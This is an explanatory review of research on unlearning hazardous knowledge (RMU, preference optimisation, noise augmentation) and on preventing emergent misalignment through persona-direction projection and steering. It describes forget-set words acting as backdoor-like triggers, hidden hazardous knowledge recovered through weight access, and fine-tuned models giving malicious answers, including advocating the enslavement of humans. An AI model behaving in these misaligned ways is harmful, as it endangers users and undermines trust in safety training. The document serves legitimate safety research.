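| Method on Zephyr-7B | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with the virus's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RMU | 28.2 | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
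| RMU variant that adds a random vector | 28.4 | 56.6 | 48.8 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 27.2 | 55.8 | 29.4 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 25.9 | 53.5 | 24.9 |

The last two methods train the model's outputs instead of giving its activations a target. Negative preference optimisation makes hazardous answers less likely, and direct preference optimisation also rewards replies such as "I don't know". Across six versions of these methods, accuracy with the virus's name ranged from 24.9% to 43.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Replacing activations is therefore not the only cause of the problem, and in Zephyr it did less damage than most of the alternatives.

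RMU did worse in the other two models. With the virus's name in the question, Llama-3-8B scored 34.4% instead of 60.3%, and Mistral-7B scored 27.2% instead of 58.2%. RMU also lowered scores on legitimate questions close to the forgotten topic, even without added words. On MMLU's college biology questions, Llama-3-8B scored 34.7%, and Mistral-7B scored 25.0%, which is no better than guessing.

The researchers took pairs of words from the forget set and measured how similar each pair was in meaning to the document it came from. Pairs closer in meaning to their document lowered accuracy more, so the failure isn't just a reaction to something odd in the list of options. Accuracy also fell as the phrases got longer. Zephyr trained with RMU scored 52.7% with two-word phrases, 48.3% with four words, 44.6% with eight and 41.8% with sixteen.

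### Why a harmless question can trigger the failure

The researchers compare this failure to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds poisoned examples to a model's training data so that a trigger word later makes the model misbehave. RMU's forget set accidentally has a similar effect. Each example pairs text about viruses or hacking with a random vector as the target, and the model can lower the loss by learning to produce that vector when certain words appear. If one of those words appears in an anatomy question, the model responds the same way.

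The retain loss is supposed to prevent this, but it can only correct associations in the retain set. The retain set here was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles published in 2016, before SARS-CoV-2 was named, so the model never saw a harmless text containing that word during training. Adding harmless documents about the virus to the retain set might be a simple fix, but a developer couldn't do this for every word in the forget set.

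On the backdoor account, the hazardous knowledge is still in the model, hidden behind the trigger. There is good evidence for this, because the researchers used full access to the weights to raise the RMU model's biology score from 28.0% to 64.0%, almost the original 64.5%.

They also prove a theorem about the effect on the output. It assumes that a forget-set word adds a small random error ε to the activation on a harmless question. Each entry of ε is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance η. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the model's output with respect to that activation, the change in the output is approximately Jᵀε, so it also follows a Gaussian distribution:

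Δ ~ N(0, ηJᵀJ)

The word shifts the output at random, by an amount that grows with the size of the error and the sensitivity of the later layers. Suppose the right answer's logit is normally 1 higher than its closest rival's. If the word changes this lead by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, the rival overtakes the right answer 16% of the time. Doubling the standard deviation raises this to 31%.

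The theorem suggests that a longer random target should make the model more fragile, because forget-set words will disturb the activations more. The researchers found this pattern when they varied the target length in RMU and Adaptive RMU at layer 7. A developer who lengthens the target to remove more hazardous knowledge is therefore likely to see more failures on harmless questions that share its vocabulary. Later layers need longer targets, so the researchers recommend intervening at earlier layers.

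The theorem assumes a random error with mean zero, but under the backdoor account, a word that triggers RMU's fixed target should push the activation in a consistent direction. To support the assumption, the researchers plotted the shifts along their two main directions of variation, and the points formed a roughly Gaussian cloud centred near zero. But the standard way of finding those directions subtracts the average first, so the cloud would be centred on zero even if every shift had a large part in common. The theorem is a useful rough guide to what makes the failure worse, but it doesn't establish that the errors are random.

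### Noise that protects ability

The proposed remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, adds a small amount of Gaussian noise to the original model's activations on the retain set during training. For RMU, the retain loss becomes:

‖h_new(x_r) − (h_old(x_r) + δ)‖²

Here δ is the noise, with variance ν in each entry. It is applied to harmless text to make the model less sensitive to small disturbances, including those from forget-set words. In representation noising, by contrast, noise is the target for harmful text and is meant to destroy information.

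| Method | MMLU with the virus's name: before / with noise | WMDP: before / with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 47.3 / 52.3 | 28.2 / 29.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU | 43.3 / 56.6 | 28.6 / 30.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, direct preference optimisation | 24.9 / 56.0 | 25.9 / 29.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 34.4 / 47.3 | 31.4 / 34.6 |
| Mistral-7B, RMU | 27.2 / 42.2 | 31.7 / 31.7 |

Ordinary MMLU scores changed by at most half a point in these five cases. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy on college biology recovered from 34.7% to 60.4%, while hazardous knowledge rose by only three points. Too much noise lowered accuracy again. The researchers tried ten noise levels for RMU and reported the best, so a level chosen in advance might do worse.

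It's not obvious why the method helps RMU. Training towards a target with fresh, zero-centred noise is equivalent on average to training towards the target without it, by the averaging argument in the previous section. Any benefit for RMU must then come from the random variation that the noise adds to individual training steps. The argument doesn't apply to preference optimisation, where the noise passes through the later layers before the loss compares outputs.

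A second theorem estimates how often the noise cancels the effect of a forget-set word, meaning that the word no longer increases the loss:

probability ≈ ½ − (1/π)·arctan(√(η/ν) / (1 + r))

Here r measures how much more sensitive the loss is to the activation when the word is present. With r = 1 and equal variances, the formula gives a probability of 35%. (The variances in the proof imply √(1 + r²) instead of 1 + r, which gives 30%, but the pattern is the same.) More noise raises the probability, but never above one half.

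That ceiling shows how little the theorem guarantees. With enough noise, the loss rises or falls at random, which doesn't mean the model answers correctly. The proof also assumes the noise is still present in the finished model, but the method adds it only during training. The measured accuracies are much better evidence than the theorem.

One experiment suggests that the noise can simply weaken the unlearning. The researchers used RMU to make a Llama-2-7B model forget a set of BBC news articles, and deliberately tried very long targets. With the longest, the model's score on the forgotten news fell from 64.2 to 13.7, but its score on other news also fell, from 64.2 to 18.0. Adding noise raised the two scores to as much as 53.9 and 51.0, so it restored the model's ability to answer harmless questions by undoing most of the forgetting.

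On Zephyr, though, slightly weaker forgetting is not enough to produce the benefit of noise. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, also raised Adaptive RMU's WMDP score slightly, to 29.1% and 29.4%. But they lowered accuracy with the virus's name to about 40%, whereas noise raised it to 56.6%.

Noise didn't help Zephyr's RMU model on the phrases of two to sixteen words, where its accuracy was 0.4 to 1.8 points lower with noise than without. Direct preference optimisation gained about 20 to 30 points on the same phrases. Models trained with noise also relearned the hazardous material faster when fine-tuned on examples from the forget set, and even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text generally brought back more of it. This makes training with noise a poor choice for a model that anyone can download and fine-tune, though a company that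 keeps its weights private may accept the trade-off.

### When the same activations help a model recognise harm

A model may use the same activations to recognise harm as to produce it. A safety-trained model has to recognise a harmful request before it can refuse, so suppressing those activations could weaken a safeguard. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) found in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* that removing a direction associated with harmful prompts made two models refuse harmful requests less often. In the image model that Batra and colleagues studied, however, removing directions associated with unsafe requests reduced harmful answers. Developers therefore can't assume that removing a direction will make a model safer just because it distinguishes harmful text from harmless text.

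Shaik and colleagues suspect that silencing neurons removes a model's ability to recognise harm. That would also affect legitimate work, such as helping a forum moderator identify abusive comments. AURA made toxic comments much harder for models to predict, but it's unclear whether the models also became worse at recognising toxicity.

Developers can partly guard against this by including refusals in the retain set, as Zou and colleagues did. Ablation at run time has no retain set. The simplest check is to send the model plain harmful requests before and after the change, and count refusals separately from nonsensical replies.

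### Why average scores miss these effects

RMU changed Zephyr's scores by at most 0.8 points on eight benchmarks covering truthfulness, common sense, science, reading and other areas. Yet one irrelevant word from the forget set lowered an RMU model's MMLU score by 12.5 points. Standard test questions rarely contain such words, so they rarely trigger the failure. If 1% of questions contained one, and accuracy on those questions fell from 60% to 30%, the overall score would drop by 0.3 points.

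A loss confined to one subject is almost as easy to miss. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if each counts equally, a 40-point fall in one of them lowers the average by 0.7 points. Mistral-7B trained with RMU still scored 58.2% on MMLU overall but did no better than chance on college biology.

Multiple-choice tests also miss refusals and gibberish. They usually take the option the model rates most probable as its answer, even if the model would have refused or written nonsense in conversation. With circuit breakers, Llama-3's average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by only half a point, while its refusal rate on ordinary requests rose by four points.

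Averages can also hide uneven protection. With circuit breakers, attacks on Mistral succeeded 7.3% of the time on average across the six languages, but 12.8% of the time in Thai. Reporting results for the worst language and the worst category of harm would show developers where protection is weakest. For harmless requests, evaluators could run each benchmark question with and without a word from the forget set and report the difference, which would take little extra work.

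## What changes when a direction is removed during fine-tuning instead of afterwards?

A developer can project out a direction during fine-tuning to keep a harmful disposition from forming, or afterwards to suppress it. Nadaf found that in a 14-billion-parameter model, projection during training prevented broad misalignment completely, while the same projection after training removed only about a third of it. The type of operation also matters, since subtracting a fixed amount of a similar direction during training doubled the misalignment in a 7-billion-parameter model.

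### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and advocated enslaving humans. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, and 6% of its answers to a wider set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it, and what the examples implied about their author seems to have mattered too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues found the effect in other settings, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

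A leading explanation is that models learn to represent different kinds of character before this fine-tuning. On this account, bad advice on one subject is evidence of a reckless or malicious speaker, so fine-tuning on it strengthens that character on every subject. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for such characters among the sparse features of four open models. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, while those related to refusal and the assistant's identity became less active. When they added a single feature's direction to a well-behaved model, up to 62% of its answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. In three of the models, they also tried randomly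 chosen features that had shifted during fine-tuning, and these had almost no effect.

If this explanation is right, a developer might be able to block the character and let the model learn only the narrow lesson.

### How a projection affects learning

At run time, projection changes only what the later layers receive. During training, it also changes the signal that travels back through the network. This signal is the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each activation, and training uses it to adjust the earlier layers. If g is the gradient at the projected activation h′, the chain rule gives the gradient at the original activation h:

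g − (g·v)v

With the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the first worked example and a gradient of (1, 2, 0) at h′, the gradient's component along v is 2.2. Projection removes that component, so the earlier layers receive (−0.32, 0.24, 0). Training therefore does not push them to write more of v, even if doing so would lower the loss. After training, the developer can switch the projection off and test the model as normal.

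### Preventing the misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B

Nadaf extracted the persona subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model first wrote a neutral answer to each of 12 prompts on a subject. It then processed each answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as carefully cautious. The answer's wording was the same both times, so the difference in activations mostly reflected the prompts' descriptions of the writer. Nadaf averaged this difference over the tokens of each answer and kept up to four main directions at each of three layers (18, 24 and 30 of 48).

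A related extraction, pooled over more layers, gave similar subspaces for medicine, finance, sport and code. Their average overlap was 0.51 on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. About 82% of the structure they shared lay outside a comparable subspace for writing style, so the overlap was not just due to tone.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model with LoRA adapters on risky financial advice, projecting out the persona subspace throughout. A second Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, judged the answers to questions on other subjects by the usual rule (alignment below 30, coherence at least 50). The main results pool three training runs with different random seeds, but the results for two epochs (two passes through the data) come from one run each.

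| Training on risky financial advice | Broadly misaligned answers | Narrow adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Persona subspace projected out | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Random subspace projected out | 27.5% | 0.894 |
| Ordinary, two epochs | 25.3% | 0.836 |
| Persona subspace projected out, two epochs | 0.02% | 0.000 |

With the persona subspace projected out, none of the 2,100 answers in the main test was misaligned. Average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so incoherent answers do not explain the result. Projection also reduced misalignment from 25.9% to zero on a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports.

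The subspace overlapped considerably with the direction for a model's ordinary assistant persona, which *The Assistant Axis* uses for capping. Projection might therefore have worked by disturbing the assistant persona in general. Nadaf checked this by making the subspace perpendicular to the assistant direction before projecting the subspace out, and misalignment was still zero.

It's surprising that projecting at three layers was enough, because the layers between them could still write along the persona directions and use them before the next projection, and the 18 layers after the last projection were unrestricted. The model apparently did not learn to use these gaps, even over two epochs of training.

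### Did the model still learn from its training data?

Narrow adherence measures how often the model, when asked about the subject it was trained on, gives the kind of bad advice in its training data. It fell by 90 percentage points, although Nadaf had decided in advance that it should fall by no more than 5.

This result is hard to interpret because narrow adherence uses the same alignment score as the main result, with a threshold of 50 instead of 30, so anything that makes all the answers more aligned will lower it. A harmless fine-tune kept an adherence of 1.000 under the same projection, but this doesn't resolve the problem, because aligned answers count as adherence when the training data is harmless.

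There are at least three possible explanations. The reckless financial adviser may be part of the broad persona, in which case projection can't remove the persona without removing the adviser too. Projection may instead stop the model from playing any bad character, which would be a problem for writing fiction or simulating an attacker. Or the model may have learned very little. A model that learned nothing from fine-tuning would also answer coherently, with no misaligned answers and no bad financial advice. The projected model's average alignment score was about 93, close to the 95 that the original model scored with a small random vector added to its activations.

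How much this matters depends on why the developer is fine-tuning. If the bad advice got into the dataset by accident, failing to learn it is an advantage. The developer would still need to know whether the model learned the useful examples in the same dataset, which narrow adherence doesn't measure.

### The same projection applied to weight updates

Nadaf also tried restricting the weights instead of the activations, by training only the matrices that write attention and MLP outputs into the residual stream and removing the persona component from the gradient for their outputs. This had no effect. Misalignment was 26.6% with the restriction and 26.7% without it, and narrow adherence was 0.819 with it and 0.801 without it.

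A likely reason is that a weight update can strengthen the persona without pointing along its direction. Suppose the updates can write only along a direction u, perpendicular to the persona direction v. If a later layer already converts u into v, the persona component will still grow. Projecting v out of the activations removes this component wherever it comes from, while restricting the updates only prevents them from writing v directly.

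The opposite restriction supports this explanation. When Nadaf kept only the persona component of each update, misalignment fell to 11.5%. If fine-tuning mainly wrote the persona directly, keeping only that component should have preserved most of the misalignment.

### Removing the directions after training

For the run-time test, Nadaf projected the same subspace out of a published, already misaligned version of the same model as it generated answers. Misalignment fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, a reduction of 36% (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). When a random subspace was projected out instead, misalignment was 28.2%. Nadaf could not tell whether some misalignment remained because the fine-tuned model also expressed it along other directions or because projection is a weaker intervention once the weights have adapted.

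Another experiment gives some support to the first explanation. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice. They computed a direction from the misaligned model itself by subtracting its average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Projecting this direction out at run time, in the layers where doing so worked best, reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Projecting it out at every layer reduced misalignment to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

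They also built a direction from the original model, using system prompts that described an evil or an ethical assistant. Projecting that direction out of the misaligned model did not reduce misalignment, which was 27.3% with projection and 21.0% without it in the same run. A direction found before fine-tuning may therefore miss part of what the model uses afterwards. This matters less for a developer who acts during training, because the disposition has not yet formed.

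Run-time intervention can still work well. When Vetter and colleagues subtracted a multiple of one sparse feature's direction from a misaligned Gemma 2 9B, misalignment fell from 17–28% to about 1% for all three kinds of bad advice. This method shifts the activation by a fixed amount instead of setting a component to zero, so it carries some of the same risks as strongly negative clamping. The choice of feature also mattered, since the features best at causing misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it.

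### Editing the weights after training

Editing the weights would avoid having to intervene every time the model runs, but Nadaf tried three such edits and none removed the disposition. One subtracted the persona component from the weight changes from fine-tuning. This component was only 0.3% of the total change, and removing it did not reduce misalignment. Another was meant to separate the model's standing disposition from its ability to portray a bad character, but it reduced the ability more than the disposition.

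The third edit removed the persona subspace from the matrices that write to the residual stream. When Nadaf repeated the extraction on the edited model, about 97% of the new subspace lay inside the one the edit was meant to remove. The rest of the network had re-formed the distinction between a reckless and a cautious writer without further training.

Nadaf also added the persona direction back to the edited model in increasing doses. Misaligned answers began to gain probability at the same dose as in the unedited model. This is weaker evidence than the repeated extraction because adding the direction to the activations bypasses the edited matrices. The later layers could therefore respond to it as before.

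Nadaf's tests rule out one family of weight edits, but not weight editing in general. All three edits translated the persona subspace into weights in the same way. The weight changes from harmful fine-tuning were concentrated in a different set of directions, which Nadaf did not try removing after training. The tests also measured the probability that the edited models assigned to prepared misaligned and aligned answers, and did not judge answers the models wrote themselves.

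### A case where the narrow skill survived

Drake and Eberstadt provide a better test of whether projection during training can be selective, because they measured the narrow skill separately from alignment. They trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-32B on Betley's insecure code while projecting a single persona direction out of five late layers. They estimated the direction from models that were already misaligned, so their method, unlike Nadaf's, requires a harmful fine-tune first. They switched the projection off before testing. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers out of 800 in each training run.

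| Training on insecure code | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.75 | 5.12 | 5.50 |
| Persona direction projected out | 1.62 | 0.75 | 1.12 |
| Random direction projected out | 4.38 | 4.50 | 6.00 |
| Inoculation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first run, 8.0% of the model's code was insecure with the persona direction projected out, compared with 10.4% with a random direction, so the model still learned most of the narrow task of writing insecure code. But the protection against misalignment was less complete than in Nadaf's experiment, although the starting rate of misaligned answers was also much lower. In the first run, misaligned answers fell from 38 to 13.

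Inoculation, the last row, changes the training data rather than the activations. The researchers added a note to each example saying that the insecure code was part of a legitimate security exercise. This removed the misalignment in all three runs and is much simpler than projection. But models trained this way can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the training data, and the rate of insecure code on a separate coding test fell from 27.8% to 9.7%.

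Casademunt and colleagues used projection during fine-tuning in 2025. According to Drake and Eberstadt, it reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in a Qwen model specialised for coding and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. The method found candidate directions automatically, but a person had to choose which to remove. Nadaf reports that removing the leading directions without this selection also prevented misalignment but destroyed performance on the intended task. Adding 100 harmless examples to the training data worked as well as projection, so projection is most useful when a developer can't change the data.

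### Why zero and a negative push can have opposite effects

Drake and Eberstadt ran another experiment that looks similar but had the opposite result. They trained all the weights of two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice while subtracting a fixed multiple of the persona direction from the residual stream, then stopped subtracting it before testing the models. The rates below are averages over three training runs.

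| Intervention during training | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 19.2% |
| Subtract the persona direction | 49.7% | 28.4% |
| Subtract a random direction of the same length | 15.5–19.4% (range) | 12.0% |

Subtracting the persona direction increased misalignment in every run. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated by making the model write more of the direction.

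Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Let p be the component that the earlier layers write along the persona direction. Suppose p starts at 3, and the model predicts the bad training data best when the later layers receive 5. If the intervention adds a constant c, the later layers receive p + c, so training moves p towards 5 − c.

| Intervention during training | What the later layers receive | p after training |
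|---|---|---|
| None | p | 5 |
| Subtract 4 | p − 4 | 9 |
| Add 2 | p + 2 | 3 |
| Projection | 0 | 3 |

Subtracting 4 makes training raise p to 9. When the developer stops subtracting, the later layers receive 9, which is more of the persona than ordinary training would have produced. Under projection, the later layers receive zero whatever the value of p, so training can't lower the loss by increasing p.

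This arithmetic assumes that training can reach the value it pushes towards and that nothing else in the network changes. It doesn't explain why subtracting a random direction reduced misalignment. It also predicts that subtracting more should always increase misalignment. In one run of the 7B model, misalignment rose from 24.0% to 37.8% and then 51.2% as the subtraction got stronger, but in the 32B model it was 33.5% at the weaker setting and 31.3% at the stronger one.

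Drake and Eberstadt put more weight on the training data. They argue that the persona is a shortcut for learning insecure code when the examples don't identify the code as harmful, and that blocking the shortcut makes the model learn the task another way. They argue that openly harmful medical advice is closer to the persona, so training on it produces broad misalignment more directly, and training compensates for any push against the direction. On this view, removing the direction could also backfire when the training data are openly harmful.

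Nadaf's results suggest that the warning doesn't extend to projection, because projection prevented the misalignment even though the financial and sports advice was also openly harmful. However, Nadaf trained LoRA adapters and Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights, so the training method could also explain the difference. Nadaf argues that the choice between projection and subtraction must be responsible, because projection reduced misalignment in the 32B medical model. But Drake and Eberstadt applied that projection after training and the subtraction during it, so the timing differed as well. Neither paper compares projection and subtraction during training on the same data with the same training method.

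### Adding the unwanted direction during training

The third row of the arithmetic table describes preventative steering, which *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) introduced. The developer adds the unwanted direction during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. The added vector already produces the shift that the training data would otherwise train into the model, so there is less pressure on the weights to change. The bad persona is present only while the developer adds the vector, which makes the method less dangerous than it sounds.

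A related result from Drake and Eberstadt fits this account. Training all the weights of the 32B model on insecure code causes almost no misalignment, and adding the persona direction during that training did not make the persona permanent. After they stopped adding the direction, 12 of 2,400 answers were misaligned, the same number as without steering.

Preventative steering has a drawback similar to that of projection. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, it prevents emergent misalignment and keeps answers coherent, but it also stops the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. With reinforcement learning, it can stop the model from learning its task at all. In both cases, the reason may be that the added vector already helps the model do what training rewards, so the weights don't need to change to produce that behaviour, and the model loses the ability when the vector is removed.

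Chen and colleagues also tried penalising the model for moving along the unwanted direction. According to Nadaf, this failed because training moved the model along other directions that could represent the same trait. Another group's penalty on features associated with misalignment worked at first, but the misalignment returned in the second epoch. Nadaf's projection remained effective over two epochs, possibly because it removed several directions at once and stopped the model from using them, rather than penalising their use. The experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure of the reason.

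### How much depends on the model and the questions?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Qwen2.5 models. Nadaf, an independent researcher working alone, used a single model, and nobody else appears to have replicated the complete prevention of misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt found a similar but smaller effect.

Emergent misalignment varies greatly between models and training methods, and a method for preventing it can't show much benefit in a model that barely develops it. Drake and Eberstadt found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code made 3.4% of its answers misaligned when they trained LoRA adapters, but only 0.3% when they trained all the weights. With LoRA adapters on the 7B and 14B models, the rate stayed at or below about 2%. Nadaf cites a replication attempt that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models.

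Misalignment rates also depend on how researchers measure them. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual tests use few questions and are sensitive to the judge and its thresholds. They scored eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with almost the same overall misalignment rate could behave very differently. A fall to zero on the usual measure is therefore good evidence that a model has stopped giving openly malicious answers, but the model might still flatter users or invent facts more often than before.
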